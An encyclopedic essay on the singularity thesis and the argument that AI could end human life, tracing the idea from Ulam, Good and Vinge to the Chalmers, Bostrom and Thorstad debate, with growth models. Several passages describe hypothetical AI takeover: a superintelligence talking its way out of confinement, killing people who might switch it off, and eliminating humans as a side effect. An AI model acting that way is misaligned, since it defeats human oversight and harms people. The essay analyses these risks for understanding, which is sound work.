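# The technological singularity thesis and the argument that AI could end human life

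## What "the singularity" means and where the idea came from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes so fast or so strange that human affairs cannot continue as before, usually because machines have become more intelligent than people. Mathematicians, computer scientists and science-fiction writers have discussed the idea since the 1950s. In the best-known version, artificial intelligence (AI) systems design better AI systems. Designing an AI system is intellectual work, so a machine that could do all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The singularity thesis is the claim that this process could be so fast that machines would soon far surpass human intelligence. Some proponents also argue that such machines could end human life, even if no one turned them into weapons.

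The singularity thesis and the argument that AI could end human life are separate claims. Some of the people who shaped the idea of the singularity expected an explosion of machine intelligence and thought it would go well.

### Three meanings of one word

Some of the confusion about the singularity arises because people use the word for different things. In a short essay, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) distinguished three schools of thought about it and identified a modest core claim and a bolder strong claim for each.

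He called one school "accelerating change" and named the American inventor Ray Kurzweil as its chief advocate. Its core claim is that advances in technology speed up further advances, while people expect only about as much change in the future as they have seen in their own lives. Its strong claim is that this change also follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when new inventions, including AI, will arrive.

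The "event horizon" school is associated with Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist. Its adherents argue that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, so once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from anything before it. In the strong version, nobody can predict that future at all, because predicting the decisions of a smarter mind requires being as smart as it is. For example, to know where IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would move next, a person would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue.

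Yudkowsky named the British statistician I. J. Good and himself as proponents of the "intelligence explosion". Intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong version of the claim is that this loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. The process then produces minds vastly more powerful than human ones before physical limits stop it.

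The core claims support one another, but the strong claims contradict one another. Suppose someone predicts what 2099 will be like by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. If the strong horizon claim is true, nobody can make such a forecast. The prediction also assumes that the curve keeps its old slope, but if the strong explosion claim is true, progress would speed up as soon as the thinking behind it ran at the speed of transistors instead of neurons.

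The argument that AI could end human life rests on the intelligence explosion, which is the subject from here on. The argument is hard to reconcile with the strong horizon claim, because if nobody can know anything about what a superhuman mind would do, nobody can know that it would be likely to kill people. People who warn of this danger have to hold that humans can predict some features of such a mind's behaviour.

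### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through the mathematician Stanisław Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of his friend and colleague. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in human life, which he wrote gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity" in history, beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. (In mathematics, an essential singularity is, roughly, a point near which a function behaves wildly.) He described the conversation in one sentence, did not record who said what, and mentioned neither computers nor intelligence. The sentence is good evidence that two leading mathematicians talked about runaway technological change before von Neumann died in 1957, but it is no evidence that either of them expected machines to cause it.

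Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the Second World War, brought machines into the idea. In a 1959 report for IBM, some years before the paper that made his argument famous, he wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work on designing an even better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow (Stafforini reproduces the passage in an online collection of quotations). Good thought the result could be Utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. He added that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. So the possibility of extinction, and the thought that it would depend on the machines' aims, were part of the idea almost from the beginning.

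Three years later Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described a path to the explosion. He thought the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, because evolution had needed billions of years for the early stages and only about a million for the human one. From the lizard, engineers could reach the level of a human baby at many times the expense, and then that of the baby Newton for a small percentage more. They could then educate the machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. At that stage there would be an "explosive development in science", far faster than any before it. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling below human genius, but thought this unlikely. An editor of the volume added a note that some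 scientific problems might hold up even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) is the famous text. It grew out of talks Good gave in October 1962 and January 1963, according to his own note, reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. It begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Since designing machines is one of these activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that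 it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The documentary film-maker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*, points out that people who quote the passage usually leave out the proviso. The proviso is odd, because Good expected the builders to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself. Barrat also quotes Good's reply to the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who had remarked that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when the usual method of making human brains was easier. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost.

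The claim that Good later came to expect human extinction goes back to Barrat. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society, a professional body for computer engineers, gave Good an award and asked him for a biography. He wrote one in the third person, but nobody read it out at the ceremony, and after his death his assistant Leslie Pendleton gave Barrat a copy. In the lines that Barrat prints, Good recalls his opening sentence about survival, attributes it to the Cold War, and says he now suspects that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thinks international competition keeps people from preventing a takeover by machines, and says "we are lemmings". New Statesman (2023) prints the same fragment, so it is not independent evidence.

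The claim therefore depends on one unpublished document and the man who found it. There is no particular reason to doubt him. The fragment ends with a remark about man constructing the *deus ex machina* in his own image, which also appears in the abstract of the 1965 paper, so whoever wrote the fragment at least knew the paper well. But the fragment supports a more modest story than the one usually told. Good wrote that he suspected extinction, and gave no reason beyond rivalry between countries. He had already named extermination as one of two possible outcomes almost forty years earlier, and had since changed his mind about which was likelier.

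Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, applied the word to intelligent machines. In a 2001 interview, he recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. His first article on it appeared in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. In a passage quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and compared what followed to the centre of a black hole, past which nobody can see. This mattered to him as a novelist because he thought a story set more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible. The passage doesn't mention extinction.

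Vinge's tone was darker ten years later, in a paper for a NASA symposium. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) listed four routes to superhuman intelligence, which were computers that wake up, large networks that wake up together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, but he allowed that it might never arrive. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the hardware of 1992 might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion, and progress might level off before anything woke up.

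Vinge thought that Good had described the runaway but not pursued its most disturbing consequences, a criticism that fits the 1965 paper better than the 1959 report. He argued that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He named the physical extinction of the human race as one possibility, and not necessarily the most frightening. He did not believe that people could keep such a machine confined, and asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Within a few years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to open the door. He thought built-in rules would also fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals.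 He expected competition to defeat laws against such machines too, because every advance in automation brings so large an economic and military advantage that a ban only ensures somebody else gets it first. Good's comparison of people to lemmings, five years later, rests on much the same reasoning.

Vinge took Ulam's sentence to mean that von Neumann was still thinking of normal progress, whereas Vinge saw the creation of something smarter than humans as the essence of the singularity. In a later talk, Vinge (2005) explained that he had borrowed the word for a place where some regularity breaks down and the rules change, and that nothing there has to become infinite. By then he described the singularity as far from certain, but still the most likely future that did not involve some other catastrophe.

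Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* came out in the same year and builds on the "law of accelerating returns" he had proposed in 1999. Under this law, the rate of change in evolving systems, including technology, tends to rise exponentially, and when one technology runs into a barrier, people invent another that gets past it. Kurzweil extended such curves to put the singularity in 2045, according to the Alignment Forum's entry on the term. Good had reasoned from what a clever enough machine could do and offered 1978 as a guess, "for what it is worth". Kurzweil's date depends instead on the trends continuing, whether or not AI research ever feeds back on itself in the way Good described.

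### Recursive self-improvement, superintelligence and takeoff

*Recursive self-improvement* is the process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones. The term applies even if no program rewrites itself. In 1962, Good considered both machines that design their replacements and machines that improve themselves. He noted that a selfish machine might not want to design a much better replacement, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

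An *intelligence explosion* is a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research. The acceleration need not go to infinity, and recursive self-improvement does not guarantee an explosion, since each round of improvement might make the next one harder. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes an explosion that needs only better software, one that also needs better chip technology, and one that needs AI to improve chip production as well. The software loop is the fastest, because developers can train a new model much faster than anyone can build a chip factory.

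*Superintelligence* means a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Good's older term, "ultraintelligent machine", means the same except that it covers every intellectual task. Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity, in which a machine thinks as a person does but much faster, from strong superhumanity, in which it has a better kind of mind. He doubted that speed could substitute for a better mind, since a dog's mind run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog time might never arrive at a single human insight.

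*Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, which may take days, years or decades. In his 2005 talk, Vinge called a takeoff soft if it lasts for years, perhaps with people still arguing about when it began and ended. He called it hard if it happens very quickly, perhaps in less than 100 hours, and without obvious warning signs. He counted Kurzweil among the writers who describe a soft takeoff, and he saw many reasons to be hopeful about that kind. He thought a hard takeoff would be more like an earthquake, and that rational planning for it might well be impossible.

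### Three ways in which AI could kill people

Discussions of dangerous AI often run together three dangers that have different causes.

*Weaponisation* is when people deliberately use AI to harm or kill other people. An example is a state using AI to design a pathogen or aim missiles.

In an *AI attack*, the system itself chooses to kill people as a step in its plans, perhaps because they could switch it off, and no human wants the deaths. This does not require hatred, just as a chess program captures pieces only because doing so helps it win.

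An AI system could also kill people as a *side effect* of pursuing some other aim on a large scale. Without seeking or planning their deaths, it could use up or spoil something they need to live, much as engineers who flood a valley for a reservoir drown animals they have no wish to harm. The Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought indifference was the more plausible danger. It warned that AIs might compete for the scarce resources on which human survival depends, and dismissed as science fiction the idea that robots would come to resent their low status as apes might.

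The singularity argument concerns AI attacks and side effects, though the line between them is not always clear. A system that kills people to get their resources is attacking them, while one that takes the resources without regard for the consequences kills by side effect, but the result for the victims is nearly the same. Human hostility can also matter even if no one uses AI as a weapon. Vinge imagined a hard takeoff as the chaotic end of a military arms race, and Good feared in 1998 that competing countries would be unable to stop building AI.

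### The argument as a chain of five premises

Yudkowsky complained in 2007 that many definitions of the singularity had no premises and no conclusion, so there was nothing in them to accept or reject. The argument for extinction, by contrast, draws its conclusion from five premises.

1. **AI comes to do AI research.** AI systems become able to do the work of the people who now develop AI, or so much of it that the pace of progress no longer depends on the number of human researchers.
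2. **Progress explodes.** The improved systems speed up their own further improvement, and superintelligence arrives soon afterwards.
3. **The result can overpower humanity.** A superintelligent system, or a group of them acting together, could get its way against the combined resistance of human beings.
4. **Its goals conflict with human survival.** What the system pursues leaves no room for living people, either because they stand in its way or because it uses what they need.
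5. **Nobody corrects it in time.** People fail to notice the conflict, or notice it and cannot agree on what to do, or try to change or stop the system when it is too late.

If all five hold, humanity dies without anyone having used AI as a weapon.

Few early authors defended the whole chain of premises. Good's 1965 paper supplies the first two and touches on the fifth in its proviso that the machine be docile. His 1959 report adds the idea behind the fourth, that the outcome depends on the aims people give the machines. Vinge argued mainly for the second, third and fifth. The philosopher David Chalmers's version, as the LessWrong Wiki's *Singularity* entry describes it, goes from human-level AI to a more capable "AI+" and then to a far more capable "AI++", so its formal conclusion comes at the end of the second premise.

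Each premise assumes the earlier ones, so the probability of the whole chain is the probability of the first premise, times that of the second if the first is true, times that of the third if the first two are true, and so on to the fifth. For example, someone who gives each step 80% arrives at about 33% for the conclusion, and someone who gives each step 50% arrives at about 3%. People who differ moderately about each step can therefore disagree widely about the probability of extinction. The chain also leaves out some ways AI could cause extinction, so a low probability for the chain doesn't imply a low probability of extinction by AI. It excludes weaponisation, and a system that grew powerful slowly, without any explosion, could still satisfy the last three premises.

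The words "in time" make the fifth premise depend on the second. If takeoff lasted 100 hours, any correction would have to come from precautions already in place. Over a takeoff of twenty years, people could watch weaker systems go wrong and change course, if they were still able and willing.

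## Why an intelligence explosion is thought likely, and the philosophers' objections

Good argued in a few lines that a machine able to design better machines would lead to an intelligence explosion. But each improvement could be smaller than the one before, so the process might never get far above human intelligence. Since 2010 several writers have tried to work out what else must be true for an explosion to follow, and whether there is good reason to believe it.

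### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, put Good's reasoning into numbered premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step failed. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is his name for superintelligence, a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises, each of which is meant to hold only if no "defeater" (roughly, anything that keeps the builders from going ahead) gets in the way:

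1. Human-level AI will arrive before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

It follows that, without a defeater, there will be AI++ before too long. Chalmers took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, choosing loose dates to make the premises easier to defend. He said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

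The economist Robin Hanson thought the conclusion too weak to matter, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would lead to AI++ by themselves. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), his response to 26 commentaries on his article, Chalmers objected that Hanson had ignored how soon AI++ is supposed to arrive. Average IQ scores rise by about three points a decade. Three centuries at that rate would add 90 points, which might be enough for AI+ but not for AI++, which would be as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. Chalmers saw little reason to think that cultural development would make up the difference in that time.

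Chalmers defines a *defeater* as anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war, a ban on research or a simple lack of interest. He kept the definition narrow because, if it covered everything that might prevent superintelligence, his conclusion would be only that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it. Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motives: people might decide not to build AI+, or AI+ systems might decide not to build successors. He was less sure that people could maintain a ban forever. When he discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, they agreed that the United States would not try to prevent such research, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to succeed first.

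Chalmers gave two arguments for expecting human-level AI. One is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a close simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to do it much faster. He later gave the argument from evolution a secondary role, partly because of an objection by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute. They argued that even if intelligent life evolves on only a tiny fraction of planets, all intelligent beings will find that evolution succeeded on their own planet. Its success on Earth is therefore weak evidence that producing intelligence is easy.

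The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an *extendible method*, a way of making intelligent systems that can itself be easily improved to make more intelligent ones. Ordinary human reproduction makes intelligent systems, but parents cannot improve the process to have more intelligent children. Simulating a brain is not clearly extendible either, since a more accurate simulation of an average brain would still have average intelligence. Machine learning is a better candidate, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers replied that this step needs only a small extension, from human level to just above it.

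### The proportionality thesis

Most of the dispute is about the step from AI+ to AI++. Chalmers's argument for it works like a proof by induction. Suppose people build a machine that is 10% more intelligent than they are. If the machine is also 10% better than they are at designing intelligent systems, it can build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. The successor can do the same, and so on. The 49th machine would be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the people who built the first.

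The argument assumes that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the *proportionality thesis*. If the thesis fails, a 10% gain in intelligence might lead to a gain of only 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine would still be more intelligent than its creator, so recursive self-improvement would continue without end, but intelligence would level off about 21% above its starting point.

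Chalmers notes that the thesis need only hold for one class of systems that people can build, and for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. Another problem is that the argument depends on how intelligence is measured. For any scale on which it works, there is another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. Chalmers therefore gives a version that does not mention intelligence. It requires an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and links between that ability and others that people care about, such as doing science or waging war. He thought the strength of these links was an open question. If they are weak, a machine's programming ability could explode without making it any better at politics.

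Chalmers gave little evidence for proportionality. He argued that a 10% increase in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs worth far more than 10%, since even among humans, small differences in ability can lead to large differences in what people design. He gave the example of Alan Turing, who designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, rejects the example of Turing. It comes from the first years of computing, when researchers had not yet used up the easy discoveries, so it cannot show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement. The example also depends on equating intelligence with the ability to design machines. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, yet could not have designed a computer. It is also not obvious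 that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was small, or that Turing's machines could design anything. These objections seem right, and they leave the proportionality thesis without its main support, though they don't show that it is false.

Chalmers himself reported a parody that shows the same weakness. A teacher in one of his audiences suggested defining a "superteacher" as someone who surpasses every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow, which nobody expects. A teacher who is 10% better than a colleague does not usually produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and human brains limit how far training can go. A defender of the intelligence explosion has to show that designing AI is different. Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of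 the commentators on his article focused on the proportionality thesis, since he thought the success of his arguments might depend largely on it.

Yudkowsky looked for evidence on the question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asked about the *returns on cognitive reinvestment*, meaning how large the next improvement is when a mind that has been improved uses its capacity for more or better thinking to improve itself again. He hoped people on both sides would write down the return curves they believed in and check them against history.

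Yudkowsky's main historical case was human evolution. The human brain is only three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, yet humans have science and cities while chimpanzees don't. Natural selection produced this difference in several million years, with no clear sign that each gain in intelligence needed far more brain tissue or time than the last. Yudkowsky inferred that returns on better brains do not fall steeply in this range. Early humans did not redesign their own brains, so their gains in intelligence did not improve the process of natural selection. If that process kept making good progress without feedback, one in which each gain also improved the designer should speed up.

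This is better evidence than the Turing example, because it covers a long series of improvements. But it is indirect, since skulls show how large brains were and not how well they worked. Early humans may also have come under stronger pressure to be intelligent as their rivals became more intelligent, which could hide falling returns. Much of the difference between people and chimpanzees comes from knowledge that people pass down and add to, so individual brains may have improved less than human achievements suggest. The evidence also stops at the human level, where the explosion has to begin.

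*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) notes that Yudkowsky also considered much worse returns, where each cycle yields only the logarithm of what went into it. Using natural logarithms, a million units of effort yield about 13.8 units of improvement. Reinvesting the 13.8 units yields 2.6, the next cycle yields about 1, and the one after that yields nothing.

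### How fast it would go

The proportionality thesis could hold even if every machine took a century to design its successor, in which case the 49 machines in the example would take almost five thousand years. Chalmers therefore distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a *speed explosion*, an idea he traces to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computer designers double the speed of computers every two years, and human-level AI systems take over the designing. After two years these systems run twice as fast, so they need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. Infinitely many doublings would take four years in total.

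Physics rules out infinite speed, but Chalmers thought that the speed and intelligence explosions could both still go far beyond human ability. Either could also happen without the other. In 2012 he argued that even if human minds were close to the best possible design, a system could come very close to superintelligence through speed alone if it did in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. The comparison slightly overstates what speed could do, because the Manhattan Project also had to build reactors and enrich uranium, which faster thinking could not have reduced to seconds.

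Bostrom dealt with speed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His formula, as Thorstad reproduces it, is:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

*Optimisation power* is the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality. *Recalcitrance* is the effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. Suppose a system has an intelligence of 100 on some scale, does all the work of improving itself, and puts in a yearly effort equal to its intelligence. If recalcitrance is 10, the system at first gains 100 ÷ 10 = 10 points a year. Its later growth depends on how recalcitrance changes.

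| Recalcitrance as intelligence goes from 100 to 200 to 400 | Yearly gain at 100 | Yearly gain at 200 | Yearly gain at 400 | Time for each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion: 10, 20, 40 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 years, then 20, then 40 |
| Stays at 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 | About 7 years every time |
| Falls in proportion: 10, 5, 2.5 | 10 | 40 | 160 | 5 years, then 2.5, then 1.25 |

With falling recalcitrance, the doubling times add up to ten years, and intelligence would become infinite at the end of that period if the formula held indefinitely. This is called hyperbolic growth, and Bostrom's model produces it too. He assumed that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, that human developers working alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months, and that the system starts by contributing as much effort as they do and contributes more as it improves.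 On these assumptions, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Bostrom thought it highly likely that takeoff would last somewhere between minutes and a few years.

Bostrom gave several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. If the first human-level AI was a simulated brain, programmers could soon simplify it and run it faster. Developers could also give a system much more to learn from, such as the whole Library of Congress, or move it to better hardware. Thorstad finds these improvements plausible but sees no reason why any of them should lead to superintelligence. He points out that people already have the Library of Congress and it has not made them superintelligent. Bostrom also suggested that a single clever idea about software might be all that is missing, or that a system might suddenly become able to improve itself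 once it reached a certain level of general reasoning. Thorstad objects that these suggestions restate the hope for an explosion without giving evidence for it.

Bostrom's evidence that recalcitrance would fall came from Moore's law. If a system's capability doubles every 18 months while the effort going into it stays the same, each unit of improvement must be getting easier as capability grows. Thorstad replies that the enormous improvement in chips doesn't show that computers have become more intelligent at the same rate, and that the effort didn't stay the same. According to a study by Nicholas Bloom and other economists, research productivity in semiconductors fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept Moore's law going only by greatly increasing its research spending. Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, and that on Bostrom's own model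 intelligence would not even grow exponentially.

The eighteenfold rise in research effort weakens the argument for an intelligence explosion less than Thorstad supposes. With one doubling every two years, transistor counts doubled about 21 times over the period, a two-millionfold increase. If yearly research effort rose eighteenfold over the same period, the effort needed to add one more transistor to a chip fell by a factor of more than 100,000. Bostrom defines recalcitrance as effort per unit of improvement, so for chips it fell steeply, although the effort per doubling rose by about 15% each time. Thorstad's other objection, that transistors are not intelligence, is much more serious, because a fall in the recalcitrance of chips is little evidence about the recalcitrance of minds.

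### Five reasons to expect a slowdown

Thorstad also gives five general reasons to doubt that AI could improve in this way. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes the claim that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until they were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

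He first argues that growth this fast for this long would be extraordinary, so its proponents need more than a few suggestive considerations to make it credible. Rapid growth often ends. World population grew so quickly in the middle of the twentieth century that a model published in 1960 predicted it would reach infinity by 2026. It is now a little over eight billion, and forecasters expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

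The population example is a good reason to be cautious about extrapolating a growth curve, but it is less useful for explaining why AI progress might slow, since population growth fell largely because people chose to have smaller families. Chalmers would call that a motivational defeater, which his argument allows for. Thorstad's wording has also become more cautious. He called the growth assumptions "implausible" in a working paper with the same title (Thorstad 2022), but "undersupported" in the published version. He still wrote in 2024 that the falsity of the thesis should be uncontroversial, which is a stronger claim than a lack of supporting argument can establish.

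Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas become harder to find, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. In the 2000s they approved less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad adds that AIs doing research would face the same problem, because it comes from the supply of discoveries and not from any weakness in the people looking for them.

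But progress can accelerate even while ideas get harder to find. Suppose that each doubling in the efficiency of AI software takes 50% more research than the one before. With a fixed number of human researchers, if the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 18 and the third 27. If AI systems do the research instead, and each doubling in efficiency also doubles how much research they do per month, the second doubling takes 9 months and the third less than 7, so growth is hyperbolic. But if each doubling took two and a half times as much research as the one before, progress would slow down even with AI systems doing the research, because the second doubling would take 15 months and the third almost 19.

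Thorstad notes that some models of an intelligence explosion, including those of Tom Davidson, now at Forethought, and David Roodman, already include falling research productivity. He answers that even a small decline adds up over many rounds. In the example, the 50% increase does add up from round to round, but research effort grows faster. The acceleration would stop only if the research needed at least doubled with each doubling in efficiency. In chips, it rose by about 15% per doubling. It may have risen much faster in other fields, and nobody can infer the figure for AI from the history of drugs or crops.

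The example also assumes that twice as much AI means twice as much research, which is a version of the proportionality thesis. Davidson and a co-author who posts online as "cdkg" make a similar assumption in *Rebooting the Singularity*, a paper replying to Thorstad and other sceptics. When cdkg announced the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that two copies of one AI system are not like two researchers, because the copies have the same ideas and training. The commenter also cited OpenAI's finding that a model's accuracy rises only linearly as computing power grows exponentially.

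In reply, cdkg asked readers to imagine a machine that could duplicate Ava, a talented researcher at a leading AI company. A company that keeps hiring engineers has to accept worse ones as the best are taken, whereas every copy of Ava is as good as the original. The copies could also study different subjects and work on different problems, so the accuracy of one model on one task is the wrong comparison. The commenter agreed that a couple of copies might increase output in proportion, but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots. Both points are reasonable, and they suggest that extra copies are worth less as their number grows, and an explosion would need a very large number.

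Thorstad's third reason is that a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process. If programmers can speed up nine-tenths of a computation as much as they like but cannot speed up the remaining tenth, the whole computation can never run more than ten times faster. AI research could be limited in the same way, because some steps, such as building chip factories or power stations, take time however clever the designers are. This is a strong objection to indefinite growth, but it leaves room for a large jump, since AI research running ten times faster would make a decade's progress in a year.

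Physical limits raise a similar issue. Thorstad points out that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that tightly packed circuits overheat, and that new chip plants cost billions of dollars. Chalmers agreed that physics sets a ceiling on intelligence, but he thought it would be surprising if evolution had stopped close to it. Both can be right, because shortages of energy and money could slow AI progress long before it reached that ceiling but well after it passed the human level.

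Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the computing power used to produce it. He cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown at the same rate, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, and Thorstad doubts that anyone wants to claim this. He also cites research on *scaling laws*, which describe how the errors of AI models shrink as developers add data and computing power. On the leading estimates, models improve less than proportionally to the data and computing power added.

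Chalmers warned that whether growth counts as linear depends on the scale. In chess, a player with an Elo rating 400 points above an opponent's is expected to score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. A program that gains 400 points every decade improves linearly on the Elo scale, but the ratio of its expected score to a fixed opponent's grows tenfold each decade. Thorstad invited his opponents to propose another measure of intelligence that shows exponential growth, and wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet supplied a plausible one.

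An intelligence explosion depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next, which neither Elo ratings nor transistor counts measure. Thorstad's evidence makes it doubtful that more computing power alone would lead to an explosion. It has less bearing on better algorithms, which could let AI systems do more research on the chips they already have.

### Weaker versions of the thesis

The disagreement is partly about what counts as an explosion. Thorstad calculates that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which he uses to show that even very fast exponential growth is often too slow for the singularity his opponents describe. That growth would be fast enough for Chalmers, whose definition requires only that AI++ arrive within decades of AI+. An argument against growth to infinity in 18 months therefore doesn't necessarily count against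 Chalmers.

Davidson and cdkg's reply centers on a similar distinction, between a weak and a strong version of the thesis. They argue that the weak version is much easier to defend but nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also defend the strong version, using evidence about progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of the conditions under which it would hold. Thorstad also allows for something weaker. He writes that falling research productivity may not greatly hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge, and he has no doubt that people could quickly make some improvements to a new kind of AI.

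*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes more to the critics. According to its abstract, the most extreme takeoff scenarios are highly improbable, but it is credible that recursive self-improvement could quickly change the abilities of foundation models (large general-purpose AI systems, such as those behind chatbots) enough to matter for safety. This thesis is more modest than Bostrom's, and most of Thorstad's objections have less force against it. Returns would have to stay high for only a few rounds of improvement, and a bottleneck that appeared after a tenfold speed-up would come too late to prevent the change.

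The moderate thesis also lends less support to the argument that AI could cause human extinction. Someone who expects AI++ can say that people would be as helpless against it as mice are against people. As Thorstad points out, someone who expects a few years of very fast progress and then a slowdown has to show instead that more ordinary abilities, such as hacking, persuading people and making money, would be enough for AI systems to destroy humanity.

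## The mathematics of self-improvement

A common way to model self-improvement is a single equation that links the speed of AI progress to the level AI has already reached:

dA/dt = k·A^p

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, A is the capability or efficiency of AI systems, and dA/dt is the rate at which A rises. The constant k sets the pace, and the exponent p determines the shape of the curve. If p is 1, doubling A doubles dA/dt, and A grows exponentially, like savings at a fixed rate of interest. If p is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as A rises. If p is above 1, it rises with A, and growth is super-exponential.

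The table starts each case at A = 1, with k = 1 per year.

| Year | A with p = 0.8 | A with p = 1 | A with p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 13 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

With p = 1.2, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 15%, so each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last. The first doubling takes nearly eight months. Because the times keep shrinking by the same proportion, infinitely many doublings take a finite time, which here is exactly five years. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses the term "singular growth" for growth that would reach infinity at a definite date.

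In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) showed that with these starting values, an exponent of (n+1)/n makes the curve reach infinity at time n. An exponent of 1.2, or 6/5, takes 5 years, and an exponent of 1.01 takes 100 years. In this equation, the curve reaches infinity in a finite time for any exponent above 1.

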